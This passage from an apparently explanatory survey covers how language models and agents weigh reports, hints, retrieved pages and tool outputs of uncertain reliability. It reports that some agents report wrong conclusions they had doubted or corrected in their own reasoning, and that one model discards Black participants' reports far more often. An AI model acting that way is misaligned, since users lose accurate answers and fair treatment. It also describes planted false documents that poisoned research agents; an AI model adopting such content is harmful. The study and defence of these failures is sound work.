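In special cases, the same data can be enough to set the power. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025), which models changing networks, calls the choice of power a barrier to adopting these methods. It learns the power from the data by using a squared-error loss. With that loss, the power acts as the precision of bell-curve errors, which can be estimated from the scatter of the data.

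Other rules choose the power so that intervals contain the true value as often as they should, or so that the spread of the final beliefs matches a benchmark. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reviews several such rules and proposes another. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that one recent rule can fail without visible signs. The rule picks the smallest power at which simulated data look sufficiently like the real data. For a standard regression model with bell-curve errors of unknown size and a conventional uninformative prior, the check's result doesn't depend on the data, and the rule usually returns the smallest power available. In Le's simulations, intervals that should have contained 90% of new observations contained 97–99%, and they were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out data. Le doesn't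 claim that the rule fails for other kinds of model.

Choosing a power with held-out data requires past cases with known outcomes. If the agent had enough of these for the freezer alarm, it could estimate the alarm's error rates directly and wouldn't need a power. Tempering is more useful when many sources have only a few records each, since the agent can pool the records to estimate one power for all of them.

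### Hedged answers in a medical interview

MoBayes, a system that diagnoses patients through conversation, uses mixing (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, *MOBAYES*, 2026). Simple pattern matching handles the clearest replies, and a language model turns each of the others into a symptom, a value and one of five confidence labels. A separate program converts the label to a fixed weight, uses it to mix the likelihoods and updates the probability of each disease. The language model has no access to these probabilities. The program then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. It gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a threshold, and gives none if the questions run out first.

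If someone in the cold store answered the question "Did the alarm sound?", the five labels would have the following effects. The last column shows the effect of tempering with the same weights, although MoBayes doesn't use tempering.

| Label for a "yes" | Typical reply | Weight | Credence in failure, mixing | Credence in failure, tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | "Yes, definitely" | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
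| Likely | Needs some interpretation | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Uncertain | "I think so" | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Unlikely | Only partly related | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Very unlikely | Almost no information, or contradictory | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The program uses the labels as confidence in Richardson's sense, although they look like probabilities that the alarm sounded. An "unlikely" yes is therefore still weak evidence for yes. If the person means "I doubt it", the language model has to record "no", because mixing can't turn a yes into evidence for no. Kesmen and colleagues also describe the weight in two ways, as the patient's certainty and as the system's confidence that it understood the reply. One number can't represent both when a patient says clearly that she isn't sure.

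Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on simulated patients, with 100 cases in each of three settings, and counted a refusal to diagnose as an error. In two settings that used the synthetic data set DDxPlus, MoBayes got 82% and 81% of diagnoses right, while the best earlier system got 60% and 56%. In the third, based on medical exam questions, MoBayes got 70%, but the best rival got 80%. All the rivals except one specially trained system ran on the same small language model as MoBayes.

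Much of the advantage on DDxPlus may come from the disease statistics, which the researchers calculated from about a million training records in the same data set. To check this, they had a large language model write the statistics instead. With these statistics, MoBayes running on a small model was as accurate as the large model alone, counting only the cases in which each gave a diagnosis.

These results are better evidence for keeping the probabilities in a separate program than for using the weights. The average weight was about 0.9, so most replies were clear and mixing changed little. The paper lists experiments on the choice of questions, the prior and the threshold, but none that replaces the five weights with others or sets them all to 1. MoBayes stayed nearly stable when the simulated patients were distrustful or dazed, while a large model working alone did much worse. The weights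 might be part of the reason, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the program.

### A tempered filter for market conditions

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) uses tempering to track whether financial markets are in a "risk-on", "neutral", "risk-off" or "crisis" state. Each day, a language model reads the evidence and assigns a probability to each state. A filter predicts the day's probabilities from the previous day's, assuming that states tend to persist. It then multiplies each predicted probability by the language model's probability for that state, raised to a power between 0 and 1, and rescales the results.

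Dixon intends the power to reduce the effect of overconfidence, but the input has a more basic problem. The language model supplies its final credences in the states, and the filter uses them as likelihoods. They would be proportional to likelihoods only if the language model had started with equal credence in each of the four states. Otherwise the filter counts prior information twice, like the agent that read "probability of failure: 31%" on the alarm's display and lowered its credence from 0.10 to 0.05. Tempering with a power of 0.5 would make that agent's mistake smaller, leaving its credence at 0.07, but the alarm would still count as evidence that the freezer is working.

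The case study uses daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large US companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The filter gave "neutral" the highest probability on 84% of days. The probability of "crisis" rose during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025 and again in June, when fighting between Israel and Iran escalated. A simple portfolio that followed the filter's probabilities returned 4.4% a year. Dixon presents the portfolio as a way to measure the consequences of uncertain beliefs, not as an investment strategy.

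The paper's table of settings omits the power, and the results don't include a run without tempering, so readers can't tell whether tempering improved the probabilities or made them worse. The right probabilities are also hard to determine, because the "true" states available for checking are rough labels based on earlier and later market movements.

### Whether the scores are calibrated

A source is calibrated in the usual sense if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Kesmen and colleagues argue that language models are good at ranking how likely things are but poor at giving exact probabilities, so they ask for labels instead. They cite 2025 work by Thomas Savage and others as evidence of poor calibration in medicine. Their source for the general claim about exact probabilities is from 2022, so it describes much older models. Its title, *Language Models (Mostly)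 Know What They Know*, suggests a more mixed result.

Labels spare the language model from having to give exact probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Kesmen and colleagues fixed their weights in advance and report no experiment measuring how often replies with each label were correct. Dixon warns that language models may be badly calibrated, sensitive to the wording of a prompt and too sure of one answer. He proposes checking the filter with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, but reports no value for it.

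The usual test of calibration would also be wrong for a mixing weight. In MoBayes, a weight of *c* means that the reply is 1 / (1 − *c*) times as probable if the recorded value is true as if it is false, so a weight of 0.80 gives a ratio of 5. Suppose 30% of patients with a fever and 6% of those without one give a reply labeled "likely yes". A weight of 0.80 is then exactly right. If half of all patients have a fever, 83% of these replies will be true, and the weight will look well calibrated. If only one patient in ten has a fever, 36% will be true, and the same weight will look badly overconfident.

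To test the weights properly, researchers would need replies from patients whose symptoms they already know, so they could compare how often each label occurs with and without the symptom. For tempering, the power should be the logarithm of the measured likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of the claimed one. If a source claims a ratio of 4 and the ratio measured from its records is only 2, the power should be 0.5.

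A wrong weight matters more as a conversation goes on. Suppose the agent hears five independent reports like the freezer alarm, each from somebody who says "I think so". With a weight of 0.50, its final credence in failure is 0.46. If the records would have justified a weight of 0.80, that credence should have been 0.88.

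## How far language models move on reports of stated reliability

MoBayes keeps the probabilities out of the language model. Many agents instead put a report and a remark about its source, such as "this alarm is right 80% of the time", into the same prompt and leave the model to decide how much to change its estimate. Researchers can test how the model responds by changing only the remark. The model may give the report the wrong weight, or it may ignore the report or take it as fact.

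### Hints from a source of declared accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small language models exam questions with four options. In some prompts, they added that a predictor had picked one option, such as D. These prompts also included how often the predictor was right and that it otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options.

This description is precise enough for Bayes' theorem to give an exact answer. Let *r* be the declared accuracy. If D is correct, the predictor picks it with probability *r*. If another option is correct, the predictor makes a mistake with probability 1 − *r*, and a third of its mistakes land on D. The likelihood ratio for D is therefore

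r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

Guo and colleagues use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. When a predictor with accuracy r picks an answer, the log-odds of that answer should change by log(3r / (1 − r)). At 25% accuracy the predictor is guessing, so the log-odds should not change. Below 25% they should fall, because a predictor that does worse than guessing is evidence against whatever it picks.

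The researchers asked the model each of 200 questions at least 200 times without a hint and 200 times with each hint, and let it reason before answering. They counted how often it chose the hinted option, which was correct for fewer than half of the questions. The table gives their average changes in log-odds as likelihood ratios.

| Declared accuracy | Ratio by Bayes' theorem | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
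|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 297 | 74 | 7.0 |
| 100% | unlimited | 82 | 8.2 |

Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds by 5.89, which multiplies the odds by 361. The log-odds rose by 1.46 in Qwen, which multiplied the odds by about 4, and by 0.40 in Gemma, which multiplied them by about 1.5. Gemma's observed ratios would be justified if every predictor were right between 60% and 73% of the time, and Qwen's if every predictor were right between 71% and 96% of the time.

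Qwen's ratio is almost perfect when the hint's stated accuracy is 95%, so a test at that accuracy alone would have suggested that Qwen follows Bayes' rule well. When the stated accuracy is 0%, the prompt rules out the hinted option, but Qwen still chose it 79% of the time, up from 49% without a hint.

Doubt about the stated accuracy could excuse part of this result. An agent that doubts the figure should adjust less as the figure changes, and it might even move toward a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy of 25% if it suspects that people mostly include hints because they are useful. But this requires the model to set aside the only thing it knows about the predictor. The models could move away from an option when the prompt directly told them to, but they failed to draw the same conclusion from a low stated accuracy. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not*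 D, the log-odds of D fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

A second objection is that the share of runs in which a model chooses D is not its credence in D. A model with a credence of 0.60 in D might choose it every time, because D is its best guess. The size of the benchmark is therefore uncertain. Its sign is more certain, because a predictor that only guesses gives the model no reason to choose the predicted option more often.

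### The right form with the wrong number

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog, without stating how accurate the source was. On average, a given source changed the log-odds of the hinted option by roughly the same amount whether the model had chosen that option in 10% or 90% of runs without the hint. The proportions among the other three options stayed about the same. Virtual evidence should work this way, with one fixed likelihood ratio for each source.

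The ratios are hard to defend. The professor's hint multiplied the odds by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma, and the dog's by about 11 and 8. A third small model, SmolLM3-3B, showed the same pattern. These figures are averages, and the effects varied widely between questions. When the dog's hint was unusually persuasive on a question, the friend's usually was too.

Training may explain the pattern. If developers reward a model for agreeing with hints and penalize it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, the model scores best by multiplying the odds of the hinted answer by a fixed factor. This is the same exponential form that Bissiri and colleagues derived for updating by a loss. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model this way, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative one more.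 Guo and colleagues don't claim that this is how Qwen and Gemma acquired the pattern.

Warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", it still multiplied the odds by about 1.6 in both models. When the professor's hint appeared inside a mock web page, a warning that the page was untrusted and that the model should not rely on the suggested answer cut the ratio from about 39 to 5.6 in Qwen and from about 37 to 8 in Gemma. A page of unknown quality can still be weak evidence, so a ratio slightly above 1 might be reasonable, but both reduced ratios are higher than the freezer alarm's 4.

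These models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. Guo and colleagues chose them because they needed hundreds of answers to every question. They also cite BASIL, by Atwell and colleagues (2025), which checks changes in models' stated probabilities against Bayesian updating, and Kawada and Kellis (2026), who use a formula to describe how models combine evidence. The formula can change the influence of the prior as well as add support for one answer.

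### "Someone said that"

Most reports don't come with a stated accuracy. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a weaker cue, whether a statement is given as fact or as something somebody said. Each item has a description of a scene, a hypothesis about it, and a further sentence that human writers had labelled as making the hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

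A model gave its probability for the hypothesis without the extra sentence and then, in a separate call, with it. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way, on 120 or 240 items.

With the first wording, the average movement in the labelled direction ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The second wording reduced it by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction was 0.9 points, and the small Qwen3.5-4B, which moved slightly further on hearsay. The table gives the average changes for one small model and three commercial ones.

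| Model | Learned: supporting sentence | Learned: opposing sentence | Someone said: supporting | Someone said: opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |

Averaged over supporting and opposing sentences, the three commercial models moved 14% to 21% less on hearsay. They mostly discounted sentences that counted against the hypothesis, whereas OLMo-2 discounted only those in favour of it. Jhang noticed this difference after seeing the results and doesn't explain it. The pattern doesn't look like the result of a single judgement about how reliable "someone" is. But percentage points are an awkward measure here, because the same likelihood ratio moves a credence of 0.50 much further than one of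 0.95.

Hearsay also raised the share of answers that moved the wrong way, from 14.6% to 17.3% in Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of movement as well as its size. But random variation could explain at least part of the increase. A model's answers vary from call to call, so if hearsay shrinks the true movement toward zero, more answers will move the wrong way by chance.

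The labels indicate only the direction in which trust should change, so the experiment has no benchmark for how large the discount should be. The right discount could vary by subject, since an anonymous speaker might deserve almost full trust about the weather and very little about a freezer. Jhang doesn't claim that 14% or 21% is too little.

The way the researcher asks for the probability can matter more than the source. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B for five estimates with weights and averaged them, instead of asking for a single answer, its movement on learned sentences fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points. That drop is about four times the effect of the hearsay wording. In gpt-6.1-sol the movement fell by only 2.5 points, less than the effect of hearsay in that model. In the three configurations that Jhang tested first, 25% to 42% of the single answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, and an answer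 already at 100% can't rise with further support.

### Reports that count for nothing

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested models with a game involving two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from an unknown urn. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The model must rate that participant's reliability as a number before it combines the evidence.

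Suppose the red urn is 70% red and the blue urn is 70% blue. A red chip that the model observes directly has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. If the participant tells the truth 80% of the time, the probability of a report of red is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62 for the red urn and 0.38 for the blue urn, a ratio of about 1.6. At a reliability of 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the report gives no evidence about which urn it is.

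Arnold and colleagues ran 660 sessions in each of ten configurations. The participant's true reliability was 0.8, but the models had only a short description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant". The table shows the reliability the models reported in five of the configurations.

| Configuration | Exactly 0.5 | Another value | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna, high effort | 30% | 63% | 7% |
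| gpt-5.6-terra, high effort | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 98% | 2% |

In every configuration, at most 1.4% of answers were above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6. If 0.5 were just the lowest level of trust, more answers should fall in that range. Terra, the larger OpenAI model, almost always either discarded the report or gave it the same weight as a chip it had seen itself.

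The models' only serious mistake was in how much weight they gave the evidence. Once a model had stated a reliability, nine of the ten configurations (all but Haiku) combined the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

An answer of 0.5 is defensible. The models often wrote that they had no track record for the participant, and in Olsson's model of source reliability, a report from a source whose average reliability is one half has no effect. But an agent that reasons this way should give the same answer for every stranger. At high effort, luna discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. In the reports it assessed, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable, at 0.85 against 0.81, so checking only those reports would miss the problem. Over all sessions, the average reliability was 0.69 for Black participants and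 0.78 for white ones.

The prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged models to choose it. Without that definition, models answered exactly 0.5 less often, but they still did so 11.7% of the time and never gave an answer between 0.5 and 0.6.

At low effort, luna did worse after Arnold and colleagues warned it that the participant's reports were not always accurate. In the sessions where it assessed the participant, average reliability fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. Luna often discarded reports it should have discounted only modestly, whereas Guo's small models kept following a page they had been warned about.

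Both kinds of error therefore occur, and which one appears depends partly on whether the prompt includes a declared accuracy. Gemma gave nearly the same middling weight to every source when the prompt included one, while terra almost never gave a middling weight when it was missing.

### Learning from a track record

Models do better when they can see how often a source has been right. Arnold and colleagues extended the game to twelve rounds, scored each stated reliability, and revealed after every round whether the report had been true. The reliability luna gave rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true 0.8. In four of the five configurations, the gap between Black and white participants had shrunk to less than 0.02 by the last rounds. Scoring alone was not enough. When luna was told that it would be scored but was never shown whether the reports were true, it discarded 97% to 100% of them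 in the first round.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a twenty-week log of river forecasts in which one villager had been right 18 times and another 10 times. The models then rated a new forecast endorsed by one of the two. The better record raised the rating by between 15.5 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 41.1 points (Qwen3.5-27B). GPT-5's rating rose by 19.3 points.

Guan gives no benchmark, but we can calculate a rough one. If both river levels are equally likely beforehand, and *k* successes in *n* forecasts imply a reliability of (k + 1) / (n + 2), we should give the villagers' forecasts probabilities of 86% and 50%, a difference of 36 points. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a difference of 37.8 points, was about right, and GPT-5 gave too little weight to the track record.

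In five of the models, the better forecasting record also added 18 to 30 points to trust in the forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. It added at most 6 points to trust in claims about spirits. Guan does not count this difference as an error, because skill at predicting a river may have no bearing on spirits. The models are older than most of those in the other experiments.

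### What a belief predicts and what it can withstand

All these experiments measure how far a report moves an answer, but not how easily later evidence will move it back. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. Starting from a uniform prior, both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.50. One more head moves the first person to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

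Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they vary the share of heads in the old evidence and in a set of *m* new tosses, and fit a line that shows how strongly the final estimate follows each:

weight = m × (effect of old share / effect of new share)

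Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior sees 64 tosses and then 16 more. The effects of the two batches are 64/82 = 0.780 and 16/82 = 0.195, so the weight of the first batch is 16 × 0.780 / 0.195 = 64. The weight should be 64 whether the evidence is a list of outcomes or a count of heads and tails, because both contain the same information about the coin.

The researchers tested nine open models, ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, without letting them reason first. They asked the models either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows how much weight five of the models gave to 64 tosses.

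| Model | Hundred tosses: list | Hundred tosses: summary | Next toss: list | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the list had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151. The difference persisted when Li and colleagues added the same 16 tosses to lists and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate of the next toss. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate based on the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

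The form of the new evidence also mattered. In several models, sixteen further tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave them as a count as when it wrote them out.

Li and colleagues also tested prompts that gave a source's past accuracy, either 95% or 55%, and its current estimate of the probability of heads. A Bayesian should discount that estimate from the start and abandon it if the tosses contradict it. Suppose a source that is right with probability 0.95, and otherwise uninformative, says that heads has a probability of 0.75. The first prediction should be 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.74. If only four of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right should drop to about 0.01 and the prediction to 0.28.

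Of the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the source and dropped it once the tosses contradicted it. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B treated the source's figure as settled and kept it after 16 new tosses. The other five models revised the figure, but gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. When asked about the next toss, Llama revised the figure too, and the other models gave it between a third and a twenty-ninth of its earlier weight. Whether a model treated the report as fact therefore depended on a change in the question that doesn't affect the mathematics.

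To explain these results, Li and colleagues propose that the models store an answer without any count of the evidence behind it, and work out that evidence's weight each time by re-reading the text. They tested this by altering some models' internal activity to push the answer toward heads or tails without any supporting text. In two 8-billion-parameter models, at most 12% and 24% of this change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference produced by genuine lists. A neutral passage about a library did not undo the change. But in Qwen3.8-27B the change lasted at least as well as one based on genuine tosses, so the explanation may not fit every kind of model.

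### Size and reasoning

Larger models did not give more accurate weights in the coin experiment. The weights of the six smaller models were wrong by an average factor of 2.1, and those of the three largest, with 122 to 397 billion parameters, by 2.5. Writing out a calculation before answering helped much more. Three of the models did this, adding the new heads and tails to the old ones and working from the total. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer was based on the mistaken count.

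Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both lists and summaries a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the corresponding list. Opus always reasons before it answers, and the researchers could see only its replies, so they can't tell whether the correct weight came from that reasoning or from the answer itself.

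More reasoning did not stop models from discarding reports in the urn game. Raising luna's effort from low to high widened the gap between its discard rates for Black and white participants' reports from 21 to 39 percentage points in the comparison that also controlled for gender and status. Claude Sonnet 5 discarded 8% of reports at low effort and 23% at high effort. A model can write down a correct procedure for counting tosses, but not for deciding how far to trust a stranger. Larger models did not always do better either. Opus 5 never discarded a report, but terra was more extreme than the smaller luna.

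Guo and colleagues tested a predictor with a declared accuracy of 25% only on Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, so these results do not establish how a large model would treat one. Someone building an agent can run the same test on the model they plan to use, declaring the same source to be right 25% of the time and then 95%, and comparing the answers with the benchmark. A good result would cover only the case of one question and one report, and an agent that calls tools over many steps can fail in other ways.

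## What agents do when retrieval or tools return wrong answers

An agent's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved web page and a tool's output all reach the language model as text in a single prompt. The program around the model usually marks where each part begins but seldom includes how often the source is wrong. For example, a "failed" status from the building's monitoring system comes without error rates like those for the alarm.

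The instructions can also invite the model to take the content as fact. The standard prompt in *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), based on templates from two popular software libraries, includes the instruction to "use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question". GPT-4 followed the passage less often when told to consider it but use its own judgement. Passages can be wrong because they are old, careless or about something else, and some people plant false ones.

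Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, treat each retrieval as a Bayesian update on the possible answers, and show that an ideal agent never expects a retrieval to leave it more uncertain. They add that language models are not ideal, and that a misleading passage can make them more uncertain. It can also make a model sure of a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues therefore train their agent by rewarding it for raising the probability of the right answer, since rewarding it for lowering uncertainty could encourage confident mistakes.

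### Sound, misleading and missing evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong evidence is worse than none. The researchers kept the agent's prompt, settings and available actions fixed, and varied only what its tool returned. The agent had up to eight steps to search a set of Wikipedia pages, look things up in them and answer. A search returned sound evidence, "shuffled" evidence (paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for), or no evidence, which left the model to rely on its memory.

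HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. Its F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. In FEVER, the agent judges whether the evidence supports a claim.

| Test | Model | Sound evidence | No evidence | Shuffled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
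| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Every model did worse with shuffled evidence than with none. GPT-4o had the most to lose, because it could score 52.7 from memory alone.

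Shuffled paragraphs are an extreme case, so Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B plausible distractors, pages on related topics that don't contain the answer. It scored 9.5, less than half its score with no evidence. A better search tool raised the score with sound evidence to 54.9 but left the score with shuffled evidence at 4.8. The agent recovered to 39.1 when only its first search was misleading.

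The low scores don't show that the models believed what they read, although Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as too much trust in the tool. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it seems to have spent most runs searching for something useful. The FEVER results suggest the same, since guessing would easily beat 3.1% and there is no reason for irrelevant paragraphs to push a model toward the wrong verdict every time. Many of those runs probably ended without a verdict, or with the verdict that the evidence was insufficient. If so, the agent's mistake was to keep relying on a useless tool when it could have answered from memory.

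A smaller test with a calculator is better evidence that a model will adopt false results. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of 100 school maths problems with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing, and 14% when it gave whole-number results that were off by about 10%. An error of that size is easy to miss, and the model uses the wrong number in its next step.

Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words in the first step of runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. A model can therefore express uncertainty about a result and still build on it.

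### What the agent falls back on

An obvious fix is to check evidence before the agent sees it. Zhang and colleagues drew two results for every search and accepted the evidence only if the two texts shared at least half of their distinct words. Otherwise, they told the agent that the search had found nothing. This check never let a misleading result through, but it helped one model and harmed the other.

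| Share of results that were misleading | Change in F1, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in F1, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

The two models have very different answers to fall back on. Without evidence, Qwen scores 22.3 and Llama only 2.9. We can use the first table to estimate when each should accept evidence that has a probability *p* of being sound. Accepting it is better if

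p × score with sound evidence + (1 − p) × score with shuffled evidence > score with no evidence

For Qwen2.5-7B, the two sides are equal when *p* is 0.44. Llama should accept evidence that has only a 7% chance of being sound, because it loses almost nothing if the evidence is unsound. GPT-4o should require a 79% chance. These figures are rough, since they assume that all the evidence in a run is sound or all of it is shuffled, but they show why one threshold can't suit every agent.

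The gate also rejected a lot of sound evidence. When half of all results were misleading, it accepted only 23% of searches, because two independent results are both sound only a quarter of the time. When 70% were misleading, it accepted 8%, although 30% of single results were sound. It accepted no misleading results because two random wrong paragraphs rarely match. The faulty calculator gave the same wrong answer whenever the agent repeated a calculation, so its errors would have passed such a check every time.

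Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect of the fallback within a single model, Qwen, by separating the 60 questions it could answer without evidence from the other 240. With 70% of results misleading, the gate raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions and lowered it by about 5 points on the 240. They treat this as suggestive because the loss on the 240 did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised F1 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

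In the cold store, an agent that rejects the alarm falls back on its prior of 0.10, which is useful if it comes from years of records. But if an agent rejects the only page it has found about a rare compressor, it may have no better answer.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in these experiments date from 2024, but agents built on newer ones also adopt false results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Each ran in two "deep research" programs, which search many times and then write a long report. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers wrote documents supporting one false conclusion and put them among the search results. They counted a failure only if the final report endorsed that conclusion.

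No report endorsed the false conclusion when the false documents were absent. A single false document raised the average endorsement rate to 54.7%, and adding up to four more did not raise it above 61%. The position of the false documents in the search results changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before their research, 44.2% when they saw them during it, and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. This fits the recovery that Zhang and colleagues observed when sound evidence followed a misleading search.

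Presentation had an effect too. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the documents looked like research papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The rate was also higher when the documents were attributed to an impressive institution (61.0%) than to an obscure one (46.2%). That gap was much larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research, at 54% against 8%. But the researchers had to give it the documents as local files instead of search results, and an agent might reasonably treat those differently.

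Before the experiment, five models with access to search, including the three that later ran the agents, had labelled every document false. The models could therefore detect the falsehoods when asked to check, but the agents often used the documents without successfully checking them.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences in one of the programs. They instructed the agent to treat retrieved claims as unverified until other evidence supported them, and they had another agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without these defences, the rate of false conclusions was 60–76%, depending on the model. It fell to 37–57% with the instruction, to 20–58% with the checking agent, and to 15–62% with both. For Intern-S1-Pro, both together did worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

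This study doesn't include agents that answer without searching, so it can't show whether search left them worse off overall. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They corrupted the results of web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant. Across 14 models, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time on average for each tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often abandoned correct answers they had given without tools. Some agents questioned the result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there.

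The rate can be much lower when an agent has its own view of the facts. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that look at an image and can call tools to analyse it. When the agent's answer was right and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The paper treats this figure as diagnostic only, because a language model judged which tool outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

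A tool can also be right about something narrower than the agent's question. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that verifies evidence but doesn't check whether the locations in it are plausible. The model then treated the tool's approval as settling the whole question. MCAS on the 737 MAX similarly treated sensor data labelled "valid" as correct.

To fix such failures, a developer needs to know where they began. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks for a store's sales and receives a plausible figure for another store, although the source table is correct. The agent might accept the figure at once, check it and receive more bad evidence, or obtain the right figure and still report the wrong one. All three produce a wrong answer, but more checking would help only in the first case.

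### When a document contradicts the model

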